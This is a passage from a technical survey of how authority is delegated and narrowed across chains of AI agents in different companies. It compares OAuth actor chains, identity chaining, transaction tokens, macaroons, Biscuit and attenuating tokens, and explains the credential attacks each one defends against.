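| Parties in each step | the actor | the agent that delegates and the agent that receives |
| Permissions in each step | none | optionally, a scope or a policy that software can evaluate |
| Time of each step | none | yes |
| Signatures | one on the whole token | one on the whole token, one by the authorization server on each record and, preferably, one by the delegating agent |
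| Effect on access | only the current actor counts | a break in the chain or a wider scope makes it invalid |

The delegating agent's signature is probably the most useful addition. A compromised authorization server can fabricate any history in nested `act` claims, but with this signature it can't fabricate a delegation by A's freight agent unless it also has that agent's private key. The draft recommends the signature but does not require it.

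Each record takes up about 500 to 1,000 bytes, so five can add 5 KB to a token. Web proxies commonly limit a request's headers to 8 KB in total. Liu and colleagues recommend a default maximum of five steps.

Of the items listed above, each record lacks the principal and the hash of the previous record. The signatures on a record cover the two agents, the time and some optional fields, such as the scope and a reference to the user's original consent. Ana's name appears only in the token's top-level `sub` claim. These omissions matter little within one trust domain, where a single authorization server signs the whole token and no agent can remove, reorder or swap its records.

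This matters more when authority passes from organisation A through B to C. B's server issues a new token and copies A's records into it. If the server wrote Bruno's name in the `sub` field instead of Ana's, the signatures on A's records would still be valid, so C could not detect the change by checking them. The reference to Ana's consent helps somewhat, since C could ask A what it refers to, but C may have no way of contacting A.

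The June text is also inconsistent about whose signature C should check. In one place, C verifies each record with the key of the server that issued it. In another, the receiving server signs the earlier records again with its own key. Re-signing would be convenient because C would need only B's key, but C would then have to trust B about what A's server recorded. The only independent evidence left would be the freight agent's own signature, if it is present and C can find the agent's key.

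The June rule for checking that the steps connect also contains a mistake. Suppose the freight agent delegates to the booking agent, which delegates to C's clearance agent. The recipient in the older record should match the delegator in the newer one, since both are the booking agent. The June rule instead compares the older record's delegator, the freight agent, with the newer record's recipient, the clearance agent. Software that followed the rule literally would reject this chain and the draft's own two-step example. The March version had the rule the right way round, so the mistake is easy to fix.

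### Joining the logs of three companies

Suppose the chairs arrive late with a customs charge that A disputes. A, B and C each have a log of their own part of the job. To combine the three logs, an investigator needs something that appears in more than one of them. Names and times are poor candidates because names are local, clocks differ and B may handle hundreds of similar bookings a day. The hashes of the grants work better. With shortened hashes, the entries might look like this:

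| Log | Grant received | Grant issued | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ana's approval | `4f2a`, to B's agent | the freight agent asked for transport |
| B | `4f2a` | `91c7`, to C's agent | the booking agent booked €5,000 of freight |
| C | `91c7` | none | the clearance agent cleared the chairs and charged €1,800 |

The investigator starts with C's charge, looks up `91c7` in B's log, finds that it came from `4f2a` and follows that to Ana's approval in A's log. If grant `91c7` itself contains the hash `4f2a`, the investigator can still trace the charge to Ana's approval even if B loses its log, but won't know what else B's agent did.

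In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu argue that a log should also record why a system allowed an action, including the authority the agent presented and its conditions. Otherwise the log may show that C charged €1,800 without showing whether the grant covered the charge. C should therefore keep the €2,000 grant as well as its hash.

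B's signature on a log entry makes it hard for B to deny the entry later, but B can still sign a statement that it booked a lorry when it didn't.

Hash-linking protects the log as a whole. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so if B changes or deletes an old entry, the hashes no longer match. However, B can recompute every later hash and re-sign the entries with its own key, which makes the log consistent again. An outsider can detect this only with a copy of a hash from before the change, so B should regularly send its latest hash to A, C or an independent party. If C has the hash from Monday evening, for example, it can detect any later change to the entries B had logged by then.

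This scheme can't reveal an event that B never logged, but the other companies' logs may. For example, if C's log includes grant `91c7` and B's doesn't, B's log is missing an entry. If an action was visible only to B's systems, the other companies' logs will have no record of it.

Reece wants logs that are hard to change without detection and can be combined into one account. Reece also notes that signatures may have to remain unforgeable for as long as a company must keep its records, perhaps until after quantum computers can break today's methods. A court can't tell from a broken hash link who broke it, and Bucci and Lu add that the value of such records as evidence depends on how the company creates, protects and keeps them, as well as on their technical integrity.

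### What a full record gives away

C doesn't need most of this information, and much of it is commercially sensitive. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a complete chain reveals how an organisation's agents are connected, which might interest its competitors. The permissions in each step can reveal just as much. If B can see that Ana's agent may spend €10,000, it knows how much she is prepared to pay before it quotes a price.

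The risk to individuals is greater. In December 2026 Flanagan warned that agents' requests can reveal what a person was trying to achieve, under what constraints, and which decisions they were willing to delegate. An airline learns fairly little from seeing someone browse flights, but much more if it sees that they told an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Flanagan is particularly concerned that identifiers meant to establish trust in an agent would let different services link a person's activities, much as web tracking does.

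One answer is to give Ana a different pseudonym at each relying party, known as a pairwise identifier. She might be `u-731` to B and `u-c09` to C, and only A would know that both are Ana. Liu and colleagues suggest considering this when a chain crosses trust domains. B and C can then no longer match their records by her name, but they can still match them by container number, amount or time, or by her agent's public key if it uses the same one everywhere. They could also use the hashes that join the logs in an investigation to join them for any other purpose.

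Pairwise identifiers also conflict with keeping the principal constant. If Ana's identifier changes at each step, C can't tell on its own whether `u-c09` is the person B knew as `u-731`.

A can avoid this by replacing Ana's name in the first grant with a hash of her name combined with a long random number. C can check that nobody has changed the hash, but it can't work out the name. In a dispute, A reveals the name and the number, and anyone can check them by recomputing the hash. Using a new random number for each job prevents B and C from using the hash to link Ana's jobs to each other. They can still link their records of the same job, and A's keys still identify A, so Ana has little privacy if she is a sole trader. The method also depends on A keeping the random number and being willing to reveal it.

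Selective disclosure hides whole steps instead of names. The June Internet-Draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to handle a chain of actors. A recipient may see all the actors, some of them or only the current one, and each option comes in a "declared" and a "verified" form. For example, B could let C see the booking agent but not the freight agent.

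If a step is missing from the chain, C can't verify that permissions narrowed there, and it can't enforce its own limit on the number of agents. A shortened chain may also look just like a spliced one. Chhaya proposes that whoever removes a step should leave a signed statement in its place. C would then know that B had hidden something, and could refuse the request if the job was important enough. C would still need B's cooperation to find out what the step was, and B might by then have deleted the record or gone out of business.

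## Exchanging another organisation's credential for a local one

When an agent from A or another customer first contacts B, B's authorization server can check the agent's token once and give it one of B's own. The booking system then handles only B's tokens, which is simpler than having it check every customer's tokens directly. An imported agent is an agent from another trust domain that B has admitted under B's own policy.

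*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) builds this from two existing standards, token exchange and RFC 7523. RFC 7523 lets a program get an access token by presenting a signed statement, so nobody has to log in at B. The IETF's steering group has approved the text for the standards track, so it is much further along than most drafts on agents. On 21 August 2026 it was waiting for an editor and had no RFC number. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) says that developers can already build the exchange into the authorization server sold by Duende, DeCock's employer, though Duende has not committed to supporting it formally.

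### From A's token to B's token in six steps

Suppose Ana's agent holds an access token from A's authorization server that carries her €10,000 freight limit, and the agent needs to book €5,000 of freight with B.

1. The agent finds the address of B's authorization server, for example in a description that B's booking system publishes.
2. The agent sends its access token to A's authorization server and asks for a grant that it can use at B.
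3. A's authorization server checks the token against A's policy and returns the grant, signed with A's key.
4. The agent presents the grant to B's authorization server.
5. B's authorization server checks A's signature, works out which of B's customers Ana is, applies B's policy and returns an access token of its own.
6. The agent sends this access token to B's booking system with the booking.

B needs A's public key before step 5, which the two companies might exchange when they sign their contract. The main contents of the three tokens could look like this:

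| | A's access token | The grant | B's access token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | A's authorization server | A's authorization server | B's authorization server |
| Audience (`aud`) | A's own systems | B's authorization server | B's booking system |
| Subject (`sub`) | `ana@a.example` | `ana@a.example` | `customer-4417` |
| Permissions | freight up to €10,000 | freight up to €10,000 | bookings up to €6,000, for A's goods only |
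| Lifetime | one hour | one minute | ten minutes |

The example grant in the draft has only five claims: the issuer, the user, the audience, and the times of issue and expiry, which are 60 seconds apart. It has no permissions, and no `act` claim to show that a program is acting for the user. If A sent B a grant like that, B would have to choose the permissions itself. B could apply its €6,000 ceiling for outside agents only if it recognised the agent some other way, such as by the agent's own login at B's authorization server. The draft allows the missing claims, but A and B have to agree to include them.

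The grant is also a bearer token. To limit the damage from a stolen copy, Schwenkschuster and colleagues suggest giving grants short lifetimes, accepting each one only once, and making the agent identify itself when it presents one. They leave the choice of measures to whoever sets up the systems.

A's authorization server can also request the access token from B and pass it to the agent. This suits a company with many short-lived agents, because B then has to recognise only A's server. It makes proof of possession harder, since A's server doesn't have the agent's private key. To solve this, the draft has A's server check that the agent has the key and put the matching public key in the grant. B's server then ties the access token to that public key.

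### One audience and no refresh tokens

The draft recommends that a grant name a single authorization server as its audience. Suppose A also stores furniture with W, the warehouse company, and A's server issues one grant for both B and W. B's server, which receives the grant in step 4, could then present it to W's server and get a token to act for Ana there, perhaps to release her chairs from storage. A's signature is genuine and the grant names W, so W's server has no obvious reason to reject it. If the grant names only B, W's server must reject it.

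The draft also advises B not to issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program can trade for new access tokens. Ana's agent could use one to keep renewing its access at B after Ana had logged out or A had revoked her permission. If B doesn't issue one, the agent has to return to A for a new grant once the old grant has expired, and A can refuse.

This lets A stop the agent at regular intervals but not immediately, because an access token that B has already issued works until it expires. A's control therefore depends largely on the token lifetime that B chooses.

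### The imported agent's authority

Three parties have a say in what the agent may do at B, and it should be able to make only the calls that all three allow. In the notation for sets of calls used earlier, let G be the calls that A granted to the agent, P the calls that B's policy allows A's agents to make, and E the calls that Ana is entitled to make at B. The agent's effective authority is then

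G ∩ P ∩ E

For Ana's agent, this works out as follows:

| | A's grant (G) | B's policy for A's agents (P) | Ana's entitlement at B (E) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book freight | up to €10,000 | up to €6,000 | any amount | up to €6,000 |
| Whose goods | any | any | A's only | A's only |
| Buy cargo insurance | no | yes | yes | no |
| Cancel a booking | unclear | no | yes | no |

If B leaves out A's grant, the agent can buy insurance that Ana never authorised. A's grant is probably the easiest of the three to forget, because B's systems work without it and A pays for the insurance.

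If B leaves out its own policy, the agent can book €8,000 of freight, because Ana's grant covers that amount and her account has no ceiling. If B leaves out Ana's entitlement, the agent can book transport for another firm's goods, which is the confused deputy problem again.

The limits can be intersected in any order, so each system can apply the ones it has. A's server applies G when it issues the grant, and B's server applies P when it issues the access token. B's booking system can apply E when the booking arrives. Waiting until then makes sense because the list of A's shipments may change while the token is still valid.

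The identity chaining draft doesn't require this calculation. It calls for authorization servers to check that a program isn't requesting more than its existing token permits. It also requires B's server to refuse a grant if the server can't identify the subject. B may also refuse for policy reasons, but the draft lets B decide which permissions to give for a grant it accepts.

### Claims transcription

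The draft uses the term "claims transcription" for rewriting a token's contents at each exchange. Either company's authorization server may add, change or remove claims, and each kind of change carries its own risks.

First, the exchange has to rename the subject, because A knows Ana as `ana@a.example` and B knows her as `customer-4417`. Either server can translate the name, but B's seems the better choice because it has the customer list. B's server has to look up the issuer and the name together. If A's server sends a grant for `bruno@bookseller.example`, B must refuse it even though the signature is valid, because otherwise A could act for the bookseller. Mistakes in the customer list are just as serious. If Ana leaves and A gives her address to a new employee, the new employee's agent may get access to Ana's account even though every check on the tokens succeeds.

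Servers may also drop claims, usually for privacy. In the draft's example, a bank tells a payment company about a customer's $10,000 transaction limit but leaves out that the customer has a premium account, which the payment company doesn't need to know.

Dropping a restriction widens the permission. Suppose Ana's grant covers only Hamburg and Rotterdam, and A's server removes the list of ports because B's format has no field for it. B will then issue a token for any port. A can't make up for this later, because it doesn't see the agent's bookings at B. If A's server can't express a restriction in a form that B will enforce, it should refuse to issue the grant.

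A can safely hide some restrictions by replacing them with tighter ones. If A knows that B never accepts more than €6,000 from an outside agent, it can put €6,000 in the grant instead of €10,000. The agent's authority at B stays the same, and B doesn't learn how much Ana is prepared to spend. If B later raises its ceiling to €8,000, the agent can't use the extra €2,000 until A updates the figure, but this does little harm.

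Finally, a server can reduce the scope. In the draft's example, a developer has write and administrator permissions but only needs to read from another company's service, so A's server leaves the higher permissions out of the grant. This is simple when both companies mean the same thing by "read".

Schwenkschuster and colleagues don't define how to represent claims after transcription. They say that a claim must have the same meaning for the server that writes it and the server that interprets it. That is true, but it leaves the organisations to agree on those meanings themselves, which is the hardest part.

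### When the two companies use different words

Suppose A calls its permission to buy transport `freight.order`, and B calls its permission to make a booking `shipment.book`. A's server puts `freight.order` in the grant. B's server is configured to translate this into `shipment.book`, and it issues a token with that permission. Is `shipment.book` narrower than `freight.order`?

The subset definition gives no useful answer. `freight.order` permits calls to A's purchasing system and `shipment.book` permits calls to B's booking system, so the two sets have no calls in common. Someone first has to work out what each of B's calls amounts to in A's terms. (The table for Ana's agent avoided this problem by describing everyone's limits in plain English.)

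Write t(x) for the equivalent at A of a call x at B. B's token is narrower than A's grant, or equal to it, if for every call x that the token permits, t(x) exists and the grant permits t(x). Here is how that might turn out:

| What `shipment.book` permits at B | Its equivalent at A | Does `freight.order` permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Book a lorry for A's chairs | an order for transport | yes |
| Add insurance to the booking | a purchase of insurance, which needs another permission | no |
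| Change the delivery address later | a change to an order, which Ana has to approve herself | no |
| Store the chairs at the port until someone collects them | none | nobody has decided |

B's permission is therefore not narrower than A's, but neither company can discover this from the information it has. A's staff know that insurance needs a separate permission, but they may not know that B's booking call can add insurance. B's staff know everything the booking call can do, but not how A divides up its permissions. B's authorization server has only the two permission names and the line of configuration that connects them. A's signature proves that A wrote `freight.order` but doesn't define what that permission covers.

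Numeric limits have the same problem. Suppose Ana's limit is €6,500 and A applies it to the final bill, while B applies its €6,000 ceiling to the price before surcharges. B's server checks that 6,000 is less than 6,500. The agent then books €6,000 of freight, B adds a 15% fuel surcharge, and A gets a bill for €6,900.

A could issue grants in B's vocabulary from the start, so that Ana would approve `shipment.book` and B's server could compare the words exactly. But A would then have to understand what `shipment.book` permits, and do the same for every other carrier it uses. B could help by offering a smaller permission that covers only transport, with a written definition that it promises not to extend. Without such a fixed definition, a translation that was correct when the companies agreed on it may become wrong when B adds a new option to its booking call.

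### What the final relying party takes on trust

B's booking system receives only B's access token. It has to trust B's authorization server on several points:

- A's server issued a valid grant for this agent.
- `customer-4417` is the person A calls Ana.
- The permissions in the token are no wider than the ones A granted.
- If the token names A's agent as the actor, this is the agent that A's server named.

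This assumption is reasonable inside B, where one company runs both systems, and it means the booking system never needs A's keys. It is a bigger one when B hires C for the customs work. B and C use the same six steps, with B in A's place: B's server issues a grant, C's server accepts it and issues an access token, and C's clearance system accepts the token. C's system relies on C's server, which relies on B's, and C has nothing signed by A.

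DeCock argues that a company using agents must be able to prove that someone entitled to do so authorised every hop, and that identity chaining will make this possible. Identity chaining provides this proof for the hop from A to B, because B receives a grant signed by A, but not for C, which receives only B's account of what A authorised. B could keep A's grant and show it to C or an investigator in a dispute. However, the draft doesn't require B to keep it, and a grant with only the five claims in the draft's example would prove little about what Ana allowed.

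### Companies that share a login provider

The identity chaining draft leaves many details open, and other drafts fill them in for particular situations. Engineers call such a document a profile.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) defines a profile for companies that already rely on the same login provider, a service that signs people in once for many applications. The profile, also known as Cross-App Access, is an IETF working-group draft, and its May 2026 version was due to expire on 22 November.

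Suppose A's staff log in through a provider, L, and that B's website lets Ana sign in through L as well. The agent gets into B like this:

1. Ana logs in through L, and the agent receives an identity token, a signed statement of who she is.
2. The agent exchanges the identity token at L for a grant addressed to B's authorization server.
3. B's authorization server, which already trusts L to identify Ana, exchanges the grant for an access token.

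L takes the place of A's authorization server here. Ana doesn't have to approve anything on B's website, and A's administrators can decide in one place which programs may connect to which services. In ordinary OAuth, two applications connect directly with the user's approval, and the login provider doesn't see the connection.

The profile is stricter than the general design in some useful ways. The grant must name exactly one audience and include the name under which B knows the agent's software. The agent must log in to B's authorization server under that name, so someone who steals the grant can't use it without the agent's credentials. However, L has to keep track of what each company calls each program, unless the programs use web addresses as names that work everywhere.

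However, Ana's identity token only establishes who she is, so it doesn't include the €10,000 limit she chose. L decides what to put in the grant using rules written by A's administrators, and those rules might let the agent's software book up to €20,000 for any buyer. The agent can request a €10,000 limit from L, since the profile supports detailed permissions, but then Ana's limit applies only if the agent requests it. To enforce the limit, A would have to record it somewhere that L checks.

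B's server then applies its own policy and may narrow the permissions further. The profile allows the server to "modify, filter, or omit" detailed permissions but does not explicitly require modified ones to be narrower. In one example, the grant lasts five minutes, but the access token the agent gets for it lasts 24 hours. If B followed that example, Ana's agent could keep booking for most of a day after A had cut it off, even without a refresh token.

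Parecki and colleagues discuss AI agents at some length, including one that calls a software company's tools for an employee, but they leave to later work how to process a token that identifies the agent separately from the user. They warn that a program might combine a valid user's token with an unrelated agent's, which is the splicing attack again. They also point out that the client software's name is no substitute for the actor's identity.

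The profile also doesn't cover the hop from B to C. The agent can't reuse its grant for B at another company, and B's booking agent can't ask L for a new grant in the same way because it doesn't hold Ana's identity token. *Identity Continuation Assertion* (2026), a proposal from June, aims to extend the profile to later hops like this one.

### Removing internal details before a request leaves

When Ana's booking reaches B, it may pass through a dozen of B's internal systems, such as pricing, fraud checks and route planning. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), an IETF working-group draft, describes a way to keep track of whose request each system is handling. A service inside B issues a short-lived, signed token when the request arrives. The token records who started the transaction, its purpose and some details of the request, and each internal system passes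 the token to the next.

B can't send this token to C, because it contains the names of B's fraud-checking systems. C doesn't need those names, and an attacker might find them useful. *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Fletcher, Kasselman and O'Dell, 2026) proposes a way to carry over only what C needs. It is an individual draft from July, due to expire on 7 January 2027.

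B's booking agent gives the transaction token to B's authorization server and asks for a grant addressed to C. The server translates Ana's identifier into one that C will recognise and issues a grant that C may accept only once. The grant should last no more than five minutes, and preferably no more than one minute. The server must leave out internal network addresses and any record of the systems that handled the request inside B. It may keep the transaction's purpose and a few relevant details, such as the address of the computer that sent the original request. It also includes the transaction's identification number, so that B and C can match their logs.

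This protects B but removes part of the origin record. C can't see which of B's programs were involved, and the profile doesn't use the separate token that would identify an actor. The identification number is also weaker evidence than the hash of a grant, because B could give any account of what the number refers to.

Fletcher and colleagues require the grant's scope to be the intersection of the transaction token's scope and the scope the program requests, and C's server must not issue a token with a wider scope than the grant. Their example breaks the first rule. A company's mail system receives a message and needs another company to rate it for spam. The transaction token has the scope `mail-delivery`, the mail system requests `spam.rating.read`, and the resulting grant has the scope `spam.rating.read`. The intersection of `mail-delivery` and `spam.rating.read` is empty, so a server that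 followed the rule literally would refuse the request.

The example is still sensible, because checking for spam is part of delivering mail. But a step in a task isn't necessarily a smaller permission. B could similarly argue that hiring a customs broker for €2,000 is part of booking freight to another country. B may well be right, but a program can't work that out from `freight` and `customs`, and Ana may have expected to choose the broker herself. Someone at B has to decide which outside services each kind of job may use and record that as a rule.

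The profile relies on an agreement between the two companies that sets out how to translate identifiers, which claims may pass between them and what those claims mean. The companies have to review the agreement whenever their services or policies change, which would be a good time to check whether `shipment.book` now permits more actions than before.

The two profiles suit different parts of Ana's job:

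| | Identity Assertion grant | Transaction Token profile |
|---|---|---|
| What the program exchanges | proof that Ana logged in | a record of a transaction in progress |
| Who can start the request | a person who has logged in | a person, a system or a scheduled job |
| What the companies need | a login provider that both trust | an agreement with each other |
| What limits the grant | rules set by administrators at the login provider | the scope of the transaction token |
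| Must the receiving company know the program in advance? | usually | no |
| Where it fits in the example | from A to B | from B to C |

B could therefore admit Ana's agent with an Identity Assertion grant, create a transaction token for the booking, and use that to hire C. A and C would not need an agreement with each other. Fletcher and colleagues describe trust in such a chain as strictly pairwise, meaning that C accepts the grant because it trusts B, whether or not it has heard of A. They also let each company decide whether to pass on a transaction number it received from another. If B's agreement with C doesn't require this, B may use a new number with C, and then only B can connect the customs clearance to Ana's order.

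## Credentials that the holder can narrow without asking the issuer

In the exchanges above, an authorization server issues each new token, and C has only B's account of what A allowed. B's booking agent could instead write the narrower credential itself, attach it to the one it received from Ana's agent and send both to C. C could then check A's signature and see what each agent passed on, without anyone contacting a server at A or B.

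Reece points out that an ordinary bearer token's scopes are typically fixed when it is issued, with no verifiable way to narrow them at each hop. Credential formats that let the holder narrow permissions without asking the issuer are much older than AI agents.

### SPKI/SDSI

SPKI/SDSI is a certificate system from the 1990s, which Ellison and colleagues set out in RFC 2693 in 1999. It treats a public key itself as the party that holds authority, so a verifier can accept a request without knowing the name of the key's owner. Each certificate states which key grants the authority, which key receives it, whether the recipient may pass it on, what it permits and how long it lasts. A verifier can combine two certificates into one if the first allows delegation and its recipient is the grantor of the second:

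| | Grantor | Recipient | May delegate? | Permits | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First certificate | A's server | Ana's agent | yes | freight up to €10,000 | 12:00 |
| Second certificate | Ana's agent | B's agent | no | freight up to €6,000 | 15:00 |
| Combined | A's server | B's agent | no | freight up to €6,000 | 12:00 |

The verifier takes the intersection of the permissions and of the validity periods. Ana's agent wrote 15:00 in the second certificate, but B's agent still loses its authority at noon. Later designs keep this basic idea and differ mainly in how they enforce it.

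### Macaroons

In *Macaroons* (2014), Birgisson, Politz and colleagues set out to design a credential that was as efficient and easy to deploy as a web cookie but that its holder could restrict before passing it on. They call each restriction a caveat. Their construction uses HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short tag. Nobody can produce the right tag without the key, and the tag doesn't reveal the key.

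Suppose A's purchasing system has a secret root key K and issues a macaroon for job 17. The tags are:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "job 17")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount at most 10,000")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "destination Hamburg")
```

Each tag is the key for the next, so s(i) = HMAC(s(i−1), caveat i). Ana's agent receives the job number, the first caveat and s1. To limit a sub-agent to Hamburg, it computes s2 and passes on the job number, both caveats and s2, but not s1. It doesn't need to contact A's purchasing system.

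The sub-agent can use s2 to add a third caveat, but it can't remove the Hamburg caveat, because a macaroon without that caveat needs the tag s1, and the sub-agent can't compute s1 from s2. When the sub-agent places an order, the purchasing system recomputes all the tags from K and compares the last one with the tag it received. It then checks that the order satisfies every caveat.

Because all the caveats have to hold, adding one can never widen the permission. The sub-agent would gain nothing by adding "amount at most 50,000". So a macaroon's verifier doesn't need rules for comparing one permission with another, and it can accept any kind of caveat it is able to check.

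Checking a macaroon requires K, which is a problem between companies. If B is the relying party, either A has to give K to B, or B has to ask A about every request. Anyone who has K can also create new macaroons, including ones without any caveats. So if A has shared K with B and they later dispute a €5,000 booking, a court can't tell from the tag which of them made the macaroon. A could limit the damage by using a different key for each partner, but that wouldn't settle this dispute or help C, which A has never dealt with.

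A macaroon is also normally a bearer token. Madden (2018), in *Non-bearer macaroons*, suggested a way to avoid this. Before each request, the holder adds a final caveat that contains a hash of the request and a timestamp, and sends only the resulting macaroon. Someone who copies this macaroon from a log can then at most repeat the same request.

### Biscuit

Biscuit, an Eclipse Foundation project, replaces the secret root key with a key pair. The issuer, A, signs the token's first block with its private key, so B and C can check the block with A's public key but can't forge one.

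The block also contains a second public key, generated for this token, and the matching private key travels with the token. To narrow the token, the holder writes another block with further restrictions and a new public key, and signs it with the private key that came with the token. Before passing the token on, the holder replaces that private key with the one that matches the new public key. The recipient can't remove the last block, because it never receives the private key it would need to end the token one block earlier. This gives the same protection as macaroon tags, but verifiers don't have to share a secret.

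Because a private key travels with the token, anyone who copies the whole token can use it. The restrictions are written in a variant of Datalog, a small logic language, so every relying party needs software that can evaluate it.

### Attenuating Authorization Tokens

Niyikiza's draft, the source of the comparison rules discussed earlier, calls its credential an Attenuating Authorization Token. Each agent has its own key pair, and the private key never leaves the agent. Each token contains the public key of the agent that holds it.

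Only the first token, called the root, requires an authorization server. Ana's agent sends its public key to A's server and lists the tools and arguments it needs. The server decides what to grant and signs a root token that contains the agent's public key. The server should also make the agent prove that it has the matching private key.

After that, Ana's agent can delegate by itself. It writes a child token with narrower permissions and the recipient's public key, and signs it with its own private key. The relying party later receives the whole chain and applies six rules, which the draft numbers I1 to I6:

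| Rule | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| I1, authority to delegate | the key in the parent token verifies the child's signature, and the child's issuer field contains that key's fingerprint |
| I2, depth | the child's depth is one more than its parent's and within the maximum, which a child may lower but not raise |
| I3, lifetime | the child has not expired, expires no later than its parent and has an issue time no earlier than its parent's |
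| I4, permissions | the child permits only calls that its parent permits |
| I5, linkage | the child's `par_hash` field equals the hash of its parent |
| I6, possession | the agent making the call has signed it with the private key that matches the last token |

By keeping chains short, the depth limit reduces the chance that an agent in the middle does harm without breaking any rule, for example by narrowing a token to the wrong container. But Niyikiza also warns against setting the limit too low, because an agent that can't make a narrower token for its helper may let the helper use the broader one.

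For I6, the agent signs each call separately. The signature covers the tool's name, the exact arguments, the token's ID, the time and a random number. Niyikiza's reason is that tokens pass through a model's context, tool results and messages between agents, where other software can read them. With DPoP, the usual OAuth method, a signature covers only the request type and web address, so it wouldn't show whether an agent asked for €500 or €5,000 of freight.

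### A chain from A to the customs broker

Suppose that Ana's grant covers customs clearance as well as freight, that all three companies use the same tool names, and that C already has A's public key. (How C might get that key, and why it should trust it, is a separate problem.) The chain for Ana's chairs could then look like this:

| | Token 1 (root) | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by | A's authorization server | Ana's agent | B's booking agent |
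| Contains the key of | Ana's agent | B's booking agent | C's clearance agent |
| Depth (`del_depth`) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Maximum depth (`del_max_depth`) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Valid | 9:00 to 12:00 | 9:05 to 11:00 | 9:20 to 10:00 |
| `par_hash` | none | hash of token 1 | hash of token 2 |
| `book_freight` | amount up to 10,000; shipper A | amount up to 5,000; shipper A | left out |
| `clear_customs` | fee up to 10,000; shipper A; any container | fee up to 3,000; shipper A; any container | fee up to 2,000; shipper A; container K-208 |

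Token 1 has to mention the container, even though it allows any, so that B's agent can restrict token 3 to one container.

At 9:30, C's clearance agent asks C's customs system to clear container K-208 for €1,800. It sends the three tokens and signs the call. The customs system proceeds as follows:

1. It checks token 1's signature with A's public key, and checks that the token has depth 0, has no parent and is still valid.
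2. It takes the key of Ana's agent from token 1 and uses it to check the signature on token 2.
3. It compares token 2 with token 1. The depth goes from 0 to 1, 11:00 is before 12:00, the tools and argument names are the same, both money limits are lower, and `par_hash` matches.
4. It takes the key of B's booking agent from token 2 and checks token 3 in the same way. The depth is now at its maximum, `book_freight` is gone, the fee limit is down from 3,000 to 2,000, and one container has replaced any container.
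5. It checks the call against token 3. The fee, the shipper and the container all fit, and no argument is missing or extra.
6. It takes the key of C's clearance agent from token 3 and checks the signature on the call. The signed tool and arguments must match the actual request, and the signature must be no more than about 30 seconds old.

C needed only one key in advance. A's signature vouches for the key of Ana's agent, which in turn vouches for the key of B's agent. Here is what happens if somebody departs from the rules:

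| Attempt | Why the customs system refuses |
|---|---|
| B's agent gives C's agent a fee limit of €4,000 | token 2 allows only 3,000 |
| C's agent delegates the job to a fourth agent | the new token would have depth 3, above the maximum of 2 |
| C's agent tries to clear container K-209 | token 3 permits only K-208 |
| C's agent makes the call at 10:15 | token 3 expired at 10:00 |
| Someone changes the shipper in token 1 | A's signature no longer matches |
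| Someone copies all three tokens from a log | they can't sign the call |

C's system could also keep the agent within its limits by checking the call against all three tokens, much as a verifier checks a macaroon's caveats. Comparing the tokens with each other is stricter, because the system then rejects the whole chain if any agent tried to widen its permissions, even when the call itself is harmless.

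The chain is good evidence of what A granted, but weaker evidence of who the parties are. It identifies agents only by their keys, so C can't tell from the tokens alone that the second key belongs to B. It also doesn't mention Ana, because Niyikiza deliberately left out the subject field, where any agent in the chain could write any name. A can still put Ana's name, or a hash that hides it, in an extra field of token 1. Nobody could change it later without breaking A's signature, but C's software would have to read the name only from token 1.

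The tokens don't have to identify the relying party they are for, either. Niyikiza recommends web addresses as tool names when a chain crosses trust domains, which would distinguish C's `clear_customs` from another broker's. The signature on the call can also identify the intended recipient, but this is optional.

Each token is 1 to 4 KB, so a chain of two or more is often too big for a request's headers. Niyikiza advises sending the chain in the request body.

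### Attaching a token to the wrong parent

Rule I5 is needed because the signatures connect each token only to a key, and several tokens may share a key. The signatures alone therefore don't show which of those tokens came before.

Suppose Ana's agent has also given B's booking agent a job for a trade fair, and the token for that job permits customs clearance up to €3,000 for any of A's containers until 13:00. The booking agent uses the same key for both jobs. It makes token 3 from the chairs token, as before, but C's clearance agent presents token 3 with the trade fair token as its parent.

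Without `par_hash`, this chain would pass. The booking agent's key signed token 3, and the trade fair token contains that key. The depth is right, token 3 expires before 13:00, and its permissions are within those for the trade fair.

The swap gives C's agent no extra permissions, but it changes the job's recorded history. If A has cancelled the chairs order, token 3 should stop working, but the swap could keep it working. If Ana personally approved the clearance for the trade fair but not for the chairs, her approval would appear to cover both. C's log would also record the fee under the wrong job. With `par_hash`, the customs system detects that the trade fair token isn't token 3's parent and refuses the call.

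### Parent tokens that stay valid

When Niyikiza announced the draft on the OAuth group's mailing list in June 2026, Madden (2026) asked why it didn't use macaroons. Madden's main objection was that the new design lacks a protection that macaroons have. An agent that narrows a macaroon passes on only the latest tag, so the recipient can't go back to the broader version. Under the draft, C's clearance agent receives all three tokens, including the root token for €10,000, which stays valid. Madden asked what prevents an agent at the end of the chain from replaying the root token to an agent further up.

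Niyikiza (2026) replied that parent tokens stay valid on purpose, because an agent often makes several narrower tokens for different sub-agents while it keeps using its own. Replaying a parent token fails without its private key. On macaroons, Niyikiza answered that the tokens are meant to cross company boundaries, where a relying party shouldn't need a shared secret or a call to the issuer. Niyikiza conceded that the design lacks the property Madden described and promised to add the comparison to the draft. In October, the draft was still at its June version.

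The reply addresses replay as long as every recipient requires a signed call. An agent that accepted another agent's token as proof of authority without requiring a signature would still be vulnerable.

The remaining difference is what happens if an attacker steals the private key of Ana's agent. Everyone further down the chain already has the €10,000 token that goes with that key, whereas with macaroons the attacker would have to get the broader credential from Ana's agent or A. This seems a small disadvantage in return for tokens that anyone can check, since an attacker who can steal the agent's key can probably steal its tokens too.

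### The drafts by Asor and by Li and colleagues

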